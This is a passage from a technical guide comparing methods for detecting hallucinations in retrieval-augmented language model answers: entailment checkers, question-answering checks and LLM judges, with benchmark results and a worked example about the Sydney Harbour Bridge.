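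Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect directly on RAGTruth's human labels rather than on NLI data, and it doesn't score premise and hypothesis pairs. The larger version, with 396 million parameters, reached an F1 of 79.2% on RAGTruth for deciding whether an answer contains any hallucination, and 58.9% for overlap with the spans that annotators marked as hallucinated. The answer-level F1 was 88.5% on text written from structured business data but only 59.7% on news summaries, where it caught 56% of the hallucinated answers. An overall score on RAGTruth is therefore a poor guide for a team that only summarises articles.

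The successors accept longer inputs and more kinds of text. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, trained a 307-million-parameter encoder and a 2-billion-parameter language model on documents, code and the output of software tools. The language model accepts 32,768 tokens and reached 81.8% on RAGTruth's answer-level test. Other researchers extended the LettuceDetect method, which already supported seven languages, to Danish and Icelandic by training on synthetic errors (*A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, 2026).

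### What the output shows about type

A three-way NLI model can in principle separate intrinsic hallucinations (high contradiction scores) from extrinsic ones (high neutral scores), but many checkers discard the distinction. SummaC's default methods use only the entailment probability, and MiniCheck merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into "unsupported" because contradictions were rare in its benchmark. LettuceDetect's training labels also merge RAGTruth's separate categories into one. Such checkers show only that "eighteen years" and the Eiffel claim lack support.

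A detector can also lose the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations when it combines scores from different source sentences. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example in which the source reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary reads "The Knicks beat the Bucks." Against the first sentence, the summary has a contradiction probability of 0.90 and a support probability of 0.03. Against the second, it has a support probability of 0.08 and is almost certainly neutral. The irrelevant second sentence therefore gives the highest support score, and a detector that took the type from that sentence would label a plain contradiction as extrinsic.

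The remedy is to find the best support and the strongest contradiction separately. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, do this in a system called HallDetect. A language model first splits the answer into claims, and an NLI model with 435 million parameters then scores each one:

claim score = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

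With the illustrative numbers above, "March 1932" scores 0.96, "eighteen years" −0.90 and the Dawes Point claim 0.01. Oukelmoun and colleagues interpret a score near zero as an unsupported addition. But the score can also be near zero when one passage supports the claim and another contradicts it, so a team should save both probabilities as well as the difference.

HallDetect's rule for whole answers is much stricter on contradictions than on additions. It flags an answer if any claim scores zero or less. Otherwise, it subtracts the geometric mean of the claim scores from 1 and flags the answer if the result exceeds 0.5. In an answer with nine claims at 0.96 and one addition at 0.01, the result is 0.39 and the answer passes. If the addition scored −0.01 instead, HallDetect would flag the answer, although the difference could easily be noise. A system that must not add anything to its source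 needs a separate minimum for support.

Like any check against the source alone, these methods can't distinguish true additions from false ones, so the Dawes Point and Eiffel claims get nearly the same probabilities. If a model did score them differently, the difference would come from something it learned in training, and the claims would still need to be checked.

These detectors also can't identify fabrication, even when they have a label for it. The detector by Kovács and colleagues labels spans as contradictions, unsupported additions or "fabricated references", but its prompt defines the last as something "absent from the context". While building their code dataset, they found that a correct call to a function defined in another file looked the same as a call to an invented one. They had to add the missing definitions and library documentation to the source before the label made sense.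 The detector would give the same label to the made-up *Journal of Harbour Engineering* and a real journal that the source omits, so it is best to look up any name it labels a "fabricated reference".

The typed labels are also less reliable than the spans. The same detector's span F1 was 0.689 when any overlap with a marked error counted, but 0.585 when the type also had to match.

### Common failures and how to fix them

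Most mistakes by entailment models follow a few patterns, which a team can look for in its labelled sample.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence spread over several sentences | False alarms on claims that combine two passages | Use larger or overlapping chunks, or a checker trained on such claims |
| Long source | More errors as sources get longer, or inputs above the model's limit | Fetch the relevant passages for each claim, or use a model with a longer input |
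| Arithmetic | Errors on durations, totals and percentages that the source does not state directly | Calculate the figure in code, or send the claim to a large language model |
| Pronouns | The verdict changes when a name replaces "it" | Rewrite the claim so that it makes sense on its own |
| Paraphrase | False alarms on sound claims that share few words with the source | Set the threshold using such claims, and have a second model check the flagged ones |
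| Text unlike the training data | The checker flags nearly everything, or almost nothing | Fine-tune on similar text, or choose another checker |

A single contradicting sentence is easier to detect in a small chunk of the source, but large chunks keep scattered evidence together. HallDetect therefore splits the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and checks each claim against every piece from every split, which takes at most 31 comparisons per claim.

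The answer also needs to be split into sentences. One LLM-AggreFact dataset, AggreFact-CNN, pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, and only 57 of its test summaries are unsupported. One of Hobbs and Hinson's commercial models judged each summary as a whole and caught 21 of the 57. Their combined system caught 33, partly because it checked one sentence at a time.

Splitting sentences further into single facts helps less reliably. When Tang and colleagues tried it, AlignScore gained 1.1 points and MiniCheck-FT5 lost 1.4. It's still worth doing when a team wants to know the type of each error, since one sentence can contain several errors, such as both "eighteen years" and Dawes Point.

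**Long sources.** *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He et al., 2026) extended an encoder's input to 32,000 tokens and compared it with an 8,000-token model on 337 answers with sources averaging 17,500 tokens. The 8,000-token model had to truncate the text in 95% of cases. It caught 6% of the hallucinated content, while the 32,000-token model caught 55%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the low recall to missing evidence, but missing evidence should mainly cause false alarms, because sound claims lose their support. The low recall suggests that the model with the shorter input limit classified unfamiliar, truncated inputs as sound, or that truncation removed part of the answer, which comes last in the input. Whatever the cause, a truncated check can fail without warning, so a system should record every input that exceeds the limit.

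A model with a longer input limit may still not use all of the text. In a separate test, the extended encoder reliably used evidence up to about 2,000 tokens away but did poorly beyond 4,000. It also scored slightly lower than LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's short sources, with an answer-level F1 of 77.0% against 79.2%.

**Numbers.** Suppose the bridge source said that work began in 1924 and that the bridge opened in 1932. Those dates would support "eight years", but only after a subtraction, and an entailment model may well return "neutral". Looking for the same digits in both texts is a poor fix. Hobbs and Hinson's system had a rule comparing the numbers in a claim with those in its source, and the rule rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones.

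Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims so that they made sense on their own. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in seven datasets, but none of the eight checkers they tested improved, and some lost more than a point. With a short source on one subject, a model can usually guess what "it" refers to. Rewriting probably matters more when a source discusses several similar subjects, such as bridges, or when a system has to search for evidence using only the claim.

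Errors on paraphrased claims are harder to fix by adding checks. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, Hobbs and Hinson's combined system accepted 71% of supported claims, while one of its component models alone accepted 88%. Most of the errors they sampled were fair paraphrases that the system rejected, or claims that it did not confirm because a trivial detail was missing.

Entailment models can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as code. Kovács and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on answers containing code, and half of the answers were hallucinated. It had a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which is what a detector would get by flagging everything. Its F1 was still 0.67, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem. Several other checkers did little better, mostly because they treated correct code as unsupported if it was not already in the source.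 Fine-tuning helped a great deal. The new 2-billion-parameter detector had a span F1 of 0.60 on the same test, compared with 0.17 for the older LettuceDetect.

Extra training data helps only if it resembles the system's own answers. When Liu and colleagues added question-answering data in which 89% to 100% of answers were hallucinated, their detector flagged too much and its F1 fell.

A checker can also do well on a test without using the source much. Rerunning the test with the source deleted is a quick way to find out. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this experiment for an encoder fine-tuned on HaluEval, the set of deliberately written errors discussed earlier. Its F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.82 overall, and from 0.97 to 0.96 on question answering. The paper takes the overall drop as evidence that the model uses the source, but the question-answering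 score barely depended on it. Such a checker has learned what a wrong answer tends to look like, so a fluent, plausible error like "eighteen years" could easily get past it.

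## Checking claims by asking questions of the source

An entailment model can flag "eighteen years", but it returns only probabilities, so a reviewer still has to search the source for the right figure. A check based on question answering (QA) turns the answer into questions, answers them from the source and compares the results, so it finds the right figure during the check.

### From questions to a score

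Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, set out the steps that most of these systems share:

1. Select spans in the output, usually names and noun phrases.
2. For each span, have one model write a question that the span answers, using the output as context.
3. Have a second model answer the question from the output, and drop the question if the result isn't the original span.
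4. Have the second model answer the remaining questions from the source. Most versions let it return "unanswerable".
5. Compare each answer from the source with the original span, and average the results.

With K questions left after step 3, the score is:

score = (1/K) × Σₖ similarity(source's answer to question k, span k)

The questions for the bridge answer might look like this. The last column gives word-level F1, which measures how many words the two answers share.

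| Span | Question | Answer from the source | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1932 | When did the bridge open? | 19 March 1932 | 0.8 |
| eighteen years | How long did the bridge take to build? | about eight years | 0.4 |
| Dawes Point and Milsons Point | Which two points does the bridge join? | Unanswerable | 0 |
| Gustave Eiffel | Who designed the bridge? | Unanswerable | 0 |
| the *Journal of Harbour Engineering* | Which journal named Eiffel as the designer? | Unanswerable | 0 |

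The average is 0.24, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the answer. The separate results are more useful than the average because they suggest the type of each error. Finding a different answer in the source points to an intrinsic hallucination, and finding no answer points to an extrinsic one. For the earlier example about the Knicks, Fabbri and colleagues ask "Who did the Knicks beat?" and get "the Rockets" instead of "the Bucks", so the error is almost certainly the opponent's name.

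### Which text the questions come from

Two systems generated questions from news summaries. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) answered them from the source only. QAGS, introduced in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020), answered them from both the source and the summary and compared the answers. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) adapted the approach to chatbots that answer from a given passage. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) added questions generated from the source and answered from the summary. Fabbri and colleagues then compared the parts of these systems and built QAFactEval from the best ones.

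| System | Questions come from | Answers come from | How it compares answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | Output | Source | Shared words |
| QAGS | Output | Source and output | Shared words |
| Q² | Output | Source | An NLI model, or shared words if the NLI result is neutral |
| QuestEval | Output and source | The other text | Shared words for the output's questions; for the source's questions, only whether the output answers them |
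| QAFactEval | Output | Source | A model trained to rate how well two answers match |

Questions drawn from the source mainly test whether the output covers the important points, so they detect omissions, which aren't hallucinations. They also can't catch most extrinsic claims. For example, nothing in the bridge source would prompt a question about Eiffel. QuestEval can even count a contradiction as coverage, because "eighteen years" does answer the question of how long the bridge took to build.

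Scialom and colleagues' own results suggest leaving the questions generated from the source out of a hallucination check. On one set of labelled news summaries, QuestEval's full score had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of consistency, while the questions generated from the output reached 0.47 alone. For ratings of relevance, the full score did better, at 0.39 compared with 0.22.

### Which parts of the system matter

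Fabbri and colleagues changed one part of QAFactEval at a time and kept the others at their best setting. They tested each version on the six-dataset benchmark from *SummaC*, with some labels changed. The full system had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on validation data. The table shows how far accuracy fell with the weakest alternative they tried for each part.

| Part | Best choice | Weakest alternative | Balanced accuracy with the alternative |
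|---|---|---|---|
| Spans | Noun phrases | Names only | 66.4% |
| Question writer | BART-large, trained to turn statements into questions | T5-base, trained on questions about Wikipedia | 67.0% |
| Answering model | Electra-large | UnifiedQA-base | 75.7% |
| Comparison of answers | Trained similarity model | Exact match | 68.4% |
| Questions that the summary can't answer | Drop them | Keep them | 73.8% |
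| Questions that the source can't answer | Score them as zero | Score the model's best guess | 72.1% |

Selecting only names did badly because the average summary contained just three, while the other methods found more than ten spans. The best question generator produced long, clumsy questions that mostly reused the summary's words. Its questions averaged about 17 tokens, against about 10 for the other generators, and the extra detail presumably helped the answering model find the right passage.

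The test understates how much the choice of answering model matters. The choice seems to make little difference, but every run used the same Electra-large model to decide whether each question was answerable, so the alternatives could change only the wording of the answers.

On the test data, QAFactEval reached 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval. This is a gain of 9.6 percentage points; the paper's figure of over 14% is the relative improvement. QAFactEval also beat the best entailment-based method in the comparison (75.7%), but that ranking is out of date because AlignScore and MiniCheck came later.

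The finding that QA and NLI scores complement each other may last longer. Fabbri and colleagues binned and weighted QAFactEval's question scores in the same way as SummaC-Conv, then combined the result with SummaC-Conv's own score in a final layer. The combination reached 78.3% when trained on synthetic data and 79.5% when trained on a few hundred to about 1,300 human-labelled summaries from each dataset. Training either method alone on the same human labels didn't improve it, so the extra accuracy seems to come from combining them.

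The gain over QAFactEval alone was only 1.7 points, and it varied by dataset. Balanced accuracy rose from 84.1% to 89.3% on one dataset and fell from 63.1% to 60.9% on another. Pooling the labels from all six datasets didn't help, which suggests that a team would have to fit the combination to its own labelled sample. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) also combines several metrics, aiming to match human judgements of question-answering output more closely.

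### Missed errors and false alarms

**Verbs and relations.** Kamoi and colleagues found that between 24.5% and 28.9% of the wrong words in three sets of summaries lay outside the names and noun phrases that these systems check. A wrong verb usually ends up in a question, where the answering model may or may not detect it. Durmus and colleagues give the example of a summary in which the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898". She was born on that date, and the quoted part of the article gives no date of death. If a model answers "When did she die?" with the only full date it can find, the answer matches the summary and the error goes undetected.

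**Bad questions and wrong answers.** Wang and colleagues checked 400 of QAGS's questions by hand. Of these, 8.75% made no sense and another 3% had no answer in the summary they came from. More errors came from the answering model, which got 32.5% of the questions wrong when it used the article but only 1.75% wrong when it used the summary. Current models would surely do better with the article.

A generated question can be fluent but about the wrong thing. In Honovich and colleagues' tests, one chatbot replied that purple was its favourite colour and lay between red and blue. Q² generated the question "What is purple?" with "my favorite color" as the expected answer, and marked the reply down even though it had used its source correctly.

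**Questions can copy errors from the summary.** Suppose a summary wrongly says that Gustave Eiffel designed the bridge. The system selects the span "the bridge" and asks, "What did Gustave Eiffel design?" The source has no answer, so the system flags "the bridge", although the bridge is real and the error is Eiffel. Kamoi and colleagues found that such copying is common. In unfaithful one-sentence summaries from one dataset, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained an unsupported detail from the summary. On longer news summaries, QAFactEval passed 93% of correct spans when the question contained no such detail, but only 65% when it did.

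These mistakes occur only when the answer already contains an error, so they make that error harder to find but don't make the verdict on the whole answer wrong. A crude baseline that flags words missing from the source located errors better than QuestEval and QAFactEval on all three datasets.

Kamoi and colleagues then had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries, but this didn't help either. Long questions repeated the summaries' errors, while short ones could be ambiguous. For example, "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in a summary that mentions only Cambridgeshire, but the article also reports heavy rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. The researchers recommend entailment-based methods, partly because a question that includes nearly the whole sentence is already a weak entailment test.

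Counting shared words gave "eighteen years" a score of 0.4 only because both answers contain "years". It can also fail to match two correct answers because they share too few words, which happened in 8% of the cases that Wang and colleagues checked.

Honovich and colleagues reduced this problem by putting the question in front of each answer and using an NLI model to test whether the source's version entails the output's version. On 600 labelled chatbot replies, half of them inconsistent with their source, this cut the share of consistent replies that Q² flagged from 45% to 32%, but it also lowered recall from 91% to 87%. Running the same NLI model directly on the passage and the reply flagged 53% of consistent replies, with a recall of 84%, although that model is much weaker than current entailment checkers.

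How a system treats unanswerable questions largely determines how well it handles extrinsic claims. In Honovich and colleagues' data, 55% to 62% of the questions from inconsistent replies had no answer in the source, compared with 10% to 15% of those from consistent ones. A missing answer is therefore strong evidence of inconsistency, but not proof. In an example from Fabbri and colleagues, the answering model found no answer to "Who will perform two shows?", although the article was about Twisted Sister's final tour and two of its concerts.

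The text that the filter in step 3 uses also matters. Dropping questions that the output can't answer removes badly written ones. If a team instead dropped questions that the source can't answer, it would lose every question about Dawes Point, Eiffel and the journal, and the bridge answer's average would rise from 0.24 to 0.6.

Each question takes four model runs: one to write it, one to answer it from the output, one to answer it from the source and one to compare the answers. The five questions about the bridge would therefore take 20 runs, whereas an entailment model would need five runs for the five claims. QAFactEval's three main models have about 1.1 billion parameters in total. Asking fewer questions saves money but reduces accuracy. On one dataset, QAGS's correlation with human judgements was 0.58 with 50 questions, 0.55 with 20 and 0.42 with five.

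### Newer versions

Direct verdicts from large language models have become more common than question-answer matching. The survey by Qi and colleagues lists eleven systems that prompt a language model for a verdict and four that use question-answer matching, the latest from 2023. The four don't include Q² and QAFactEval, which the survey places with the entailment methods. But *QFS-Composer* (2026), a paper on summarisation in languages with few resources, still presents the older systems QAGS and QuestEval as ways to evaluate summaries.

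*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that still uses questions but no longer has a model answer them. The method splits each sentence into question-answer pairs, each linking one verb or event to one detail. An entailment model or language model then checks whether the source supports each pair.

In one example from Cattan and colleagues, a summary refers to "a man who died of measles", but the article doesn't establish the cause of death. Q² generates the question "Who died of measles?" and wrongly marks "a man" as the error. Their method checks who died, which the article supports, separately from how he died, which it doesn't. It can also catch wrong verbs and relations more directly, because every question-answer pair is about a verb or an event.

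The test data included answers from generative search engines, which the researchers checked against the web pages the engines cited. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged the pairs with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 82% across three kinds of text, and the much smaller MiniCheck reached 70% to 78%. Rewriting the pairs as ordinary statements lowered another model's balanced accuracy by 3 to 6 points. The small model that did the rewriting may have caused some of that loss.

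A large language model can also run the original pipeline, writing all the questions in one call and answering them in another, so the number of calls no longer has to grow with the number of questions. Using one should reduce nonsensical questions and wrong answers, but it probably won't stop errors from being copied into questions, since even human writers couldn't prevent that.

It also adds a risk, because a large model may know which points the bridge joins and answer "Dawes Point and Milsons Point" from memory. The check would then pass a claim that the source doesn't support. A team can guard against this by requiring a quotation with every answer and checking in code that the quotation appears in the source. This doesn't remove the risk entirely, because a quotation can appear in the source without supporting the answer.

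The same pipeline can answer questions using retrieved evidence instead of the original source. Questions make good search queries because they can leave out the detail in doubt. A search for "Who designed the Sydney Harbour Bridge?" doesn't bias the results towards Eiffel, and the answer from the National Museum of Australia's page would be "Dorman Long".

### Showing a reviewer the conflicting fact

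An entailment model is usually better for giving a routine verdict on every answer because it needs less computation and avoids the problem of copied errors. Questions are more useful when a person has to correct the answer. "How long did the bridge take to build? Answer: eighteen years. Source: about eight years" shows a reviewer what to fix, unlike a score of 0.02. Newer detectors can also explain their verdicts. *FaithLens* (2025) criticises small detectors for returning a verdict without a reason and introduces one that gives both, but a question with two short answers is quicker to check than a paragraph of reasoning.

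The method works best on names, dates, amounts and other details with one short answer. If every output has to contain the same details, such as the parties and end date of a contract, a team can write the questions before the output exists, so they can't copy its errors. These questions will miss any extra claim nobody thought to ask about, so the system still needs another check for extrinsic hallucinations.

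## Using a language model as the judge of faithfulness

An LLM judge is a large language model that is given a source, a claim and instructions, and decides whether the source supports the claim. In the same step, it can quote the passage that supports or contradicts the claim. It needs no training data, and a team can change what counts as an error by editing a sentence in the instructions. But it usually costs more per check than a small entailment model, and it may rely on its own knowledge of the world when it should judge the claim only against the source.

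### A prompt for the bridge answer

This prompt checks one claim at a time:

> Judge the claim against the source only. Ignore anything else you know, even if you are certain the claim is true.
>
> First copy, word for word, the passage most relevant to the claim, or write "none". Then choose one label.
>
> - Supported: the passage states or clearly implies every part of the claim, with the same certainty.
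> - Contradicted: some part of the claim cannot be true if the passage is true.
> - Not mentioned: anything else.
>
> Source: The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened on 19 March 1932 after about eight years of construction.
>
> Claim: The Sydney Harbour Bridge joins Dawes Point and Milsons Point.

The right output here is "none" and "not mentioned". For the claim about eighteen years, it is "after about eight years of construction" and "contradicted".

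| Part of the prompt | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| One claim at a time | A single error going unnoticed in a mostly sound answer |
| The source only | Passing the Dawes Point claim because it is true |
| Separate labels for "contradicted" and "not mentioned" | Treating "eighteen years" and the Eiffel claim as the same kind of error |
| A quotation before the label | A verdict from memory, with no passage behind it |
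| "Every part" and "the same degree of certainty" | Passing a half-supported claim, or a rumour restated as fact |

As with question answering, code should check that the quotation appears in the source and reject any "supported" verdict that lacks a quotation. This check can't show that the quoted passage supports the claim. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested judges on notes that an AI system had saved to its memory, some of which had turned hearsay into fact. One judge quoted the source on 89 of 90 items but missed 14 of the 20 real notes that a human labeller had flagged as misleading, often because the "core fact" had survived. A newer model did better but still fell short of the human labeller. The experiment used only one prompt, so adding an explicit rule about certainty may help.

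### One verdict or a verdict for each claim

The cheapest design asks for a single verdict on the whole answer. The alternative splits the answer into claims first, and can then report the share that the source supports. *HalluScan* (2026) defines its score this way:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The bridge answer would score 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. But HalluScan's prompt has the judge use both the context and general knowledge, so the Dawes Point claim could also count as supported and raise the score to 0.4. That test may suit a travel assistant, but it is wrong for a system that must answer only from its manuals.

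Checking claims separately does not always improve the verdict on the whole answer. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with judging the whole summary at once, using four collections of labelled summaries. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of each method, with the better of two prompts used for judging the whole summary.

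| Judge | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini-high | 72.1% | 76.2% |

Splitting helped the weakest judge a lot, but the four stronger ones did better with the whole summary. One likely reason is that each additional claim creates another chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound claims and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of sound answers that contain ten claims. The prompts also differed between the two designs, so splitting may not explain the whole gap. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) attributes the advantage of its claim-checking system, RT4CHART, over whole-answer scoring mainly to better recall.

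A team that only needs to pass or reject an answer can reasonably start by asking the judge for one verdict on the whole answer. If the team wants to know what is wrong and what type of hallucination it is, the judge has to check each claim separately.

Recent language model judges score claims much as people do. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 with RAGAS, a toolkit that scores answers claim by claim, and had two experts score 50 of the same answers. The correlation was 0.83 between the judge's scores and the human scores, and 0.96 between the two experts' scores. The judge was slightly more lenient than the experts. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.02 above one expert's and 0.06 above the other's.

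Many prompts don't separate types of error. The sentence-level prompt that Zhang and colleagues used has the judge label both contradictions and unsupported additions "not faithful", and choose that label when in doubt. This is fine for counting unfaithful sentences, but someone would have to judge them all again to find the ones that contradict the source.

### Adding examples, more judges or training

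Labelled examples in the prompt help most when they closely resemble the case at hand. Three general examples made almost no difference on TRIVIA+. FaithJudge, a method from Tamber and colleagues, instead gives the judge other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them. On FaithBench, a set of article summaries on which detectors often disagree, it raised o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy from 68.8%, the best result without examples, to 84.0%.

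That gain depends on having labelled answers for the same source. A company can collect them if it is comparing several models on a fixed set of articles, or if its support system answers from the same few manuals every day, but not if its system fetches a new page for every question.

Choosing a good judge helped more than adding judges. On FaithBench, majority votes of three and four judges reached 80.7% and 80.2%, both below o3-mini-high alone. A vote can remove only the errors that the judges do not share. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), judges from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families graded whether answers were correct and were unanimous on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings, so one judge would have given nearly the same results with a third of the calls. Disagreement between judges is more useful for choosing cases for a person to review.

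The last option is to train a judge for the task. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) presents an open model for detecting hallucinations in RAG answers, together with HaluBench, a test of 15,000 examples. The model comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to its maker, Patronus AI, fine-tuning improved the smaller version by 13.3% over the Llama 3 model it started from, and the larger one was 8.3% more accurate than GPT-4o on medical questions. Patronus AI's *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model* reports that a later 8-billion-parameter version, trained on long sources, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2.2% on HaluBench.

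These comparisons are with models from 2024, and Patronus AI built both the judge and the benchmark, so the results don't show that Lynx would beat a current frontier model. The better reason to use Lynx is that a team can run an 8-billion-parameter model on its own hardware, which keeps private documents in-house. *HalluGuard* describes a similar option, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, which also has 8 billion parameters and gives yes/no scores with optional reasoning.

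### True claims that the source does not contain

Judges mainly miss true additions, which are claims that are correct but absent from the source. A judge that has learned from its training data which points the bridge joins may label the Dawes Point claim "supported", although the source contains nothing about it. An entailment model can make the same mistake, but a large language model has learned far more facts that could cause it.

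FHSumBench tests whether a language model can judge both whether a summary is faithful to its article and whether it is factually correct. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with sound news summaries and added a short description to a name in some of them. For a summary that mentions a hospital in Belfast, "a city of the United Kingdom" is a true addition and "a city in America" is a false one. The benchmark has 1,336 summaries, of which 501 have true additions, 410 have false additions and 425 were left sound.

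GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.46 unaided. With two-stage retrieval, which first looks for evidence in the article and then searches a knowledge base for whatever is missing, it reached 0.50. Random guessing scored 0.32. The shares that GPT-4o classified correctly in each class are more informative:

| Method | True additions | False additions | Sound summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 41% | 95% | 51% |
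| Told to think step by step | 22% | 94% | 73% |
| Two-stage retrieval | 44% | 83% | 65% |

The F1 scores understate GPT-4o's performance. Its unaided recall averages 0.62 over the three classes, but the reported recall is 0.465, exactly three quarters of that. The calculation seems to have included a fourth class, "faithful but false", which has no examples in the benchmark. The random baseline was averaged over three classes, so the two scores aren't comparable. On three classes, GPT-4o's unaided F1 would be about 0.61, though it would still be weak on true additions.

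Qi, Cao and colleagues then analysed 30 errors from the step-by-step runs. In 63.3% of them, GPT-4o had judged the summary faithful because it either relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the added fact came from the article. In another 30%, it had called an addition false for lack of evidence, and the remaining 6.7% were reasoning errors. In one case, the summary called Scotland a "home nation of the United Kingdom". GPT-4o noted that the phrase was factual but irrelevant to the study described in the article, then concluded that the summary was faithful. Two-stage retrieval corrected 57.9% of the errors in which GPT-4o had judged a summary faithful.

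FaithBench shows the same pattern in ordinary summaries, without planted facts. Its annotators labelled an addition "benign" if it was missing from the article but supported by world knowledge. FaithJudge caught 81% of the summaries with contradictions or harmful additions (322 of 396), but only 40% of those with benign additions (34 of 84). When it could choose "benign" as a separate label, it applied that label to just 10 of those 84 summaries and called 51 consistent. It made these errors even with annotated summaries of the same article in its prompt.

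These results are for older models, and newer ones are better at putting the supplied text first. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade answers against them. When the replacement was a random answer of the same kind, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points on four sets of questions, while GPT-5's fell by less than three. In most errors, the judge rejected an answer that matched the altered reference. In the bridge example, the judge would flag "eighteen years" even though the source said eighteen.

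The same study tested whether prompting could reduce GPT-4o's loss. A direct instruction to follow the reference cut it from 37 points to 23 on one set. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped when the altered reference was plausible, but often increased the loss when it was implausible, from 49 points to 66 on science questions. Models trained to reason did much better. With random replacements, the standard version of Qwen-3-30B lost between 13 and 49 points, while its reasoning version lost between 2 and 14.

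A reference that leaves out a fact causes a different problem from one that conflicts with the judge's knowledge. The best evidence on omissions for 2026 models is the gap Valjakka and colleagues found between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. With the faithfulness-style prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 sound answers in their full set, and Opus 4.7 flagged 84. In a follow-up test, removing details that went beyond the short reference answer cut the share of sound answers flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%, so the added details caused much of the flagging.

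For a system that must not add anything, GPT-5.4's strictness is mostly what a team wants, while Opus 4.7 would probably accept many true additions. These two recent models differ more than most prompts do, so a team can't assume that a newer judge will reliably flag such additions. A team can easily test its own judge by adding true facts to faithful answers, as FHSumBench does, and counting how many the judge labels "supported". Well-known facts suit this test best because the judge is most likely to have learned them in training.

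### Judges compared with other metrics

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest comparison of judges with other detectors. They applied six sets of metrics to the output of 37 language models, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. To see which metrics agree with people, they used five existing collections of labelled answers, three from the dialogue benchmark BEGIN and two from HaluEval.

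| Metric | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Combination of five metrics, including GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Q², the question-answering check | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Critic, an entailment model trained on dialogue | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Similarity in meaning to the source | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| UniEval's consistency score | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

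GPT-4 was the most dependable metric because it did not do badly on any collection, but it was best on only two of the five. On HaluEval's question-answering set, it scored 0.66, while Q² scored 0.82 and the combination scored 0.93. The averages are only roughly comparable because GPT-4 and Critic were scored by weighted F1 and the others by area under a precision-recall curve.

The study also found that UniEval's consistency score and the similarity metric flagged every answer in two of the BEGIN collections. Most answers in those collections are hallucinated, so the two metrics' correct verdicts overlapped heavily with those of GPT-4 and Critic. A team that validates a cheap metric by its agreement with a judge could therefore accept one that can't distinguish faithful answers from hallucinated ones, especially if most of its test answers are hallucinated.

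### Judging conversations without a source

Sometimes there is no source, and the judge has only the user's question and its own knowledge. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, a benchmark for this case. It contains 400 real conversations from 2023, each with two question-answer pairs. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%), and in 60% of the answers about mathematics. Of the hallucinated answers, 157 conflicted with known facts, 85 with the user's request and 9 with something earlier in the conversation.

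Six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters then judged the answers. Qwen-3-32B had the best F1, 63.9%, while Gemma-3-27B had the best recall, 72.1%, with a precision of 53.9%. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 47.8%. Mistral-7B scored below that baseline, and three other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama, exceeded the baseline by at most four points. No combination of judges was better than Qwen-3-32B alone. Adding the first exchange as context for the second helped Qwen slightly and lowered every other model's F1.

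People also found the task difficult. Pairs of annotators scored against each other averaged an F1 of 73.8%, about ten points above the best judge. Frontier models would presumably do better than these six, particularly on mathematics.

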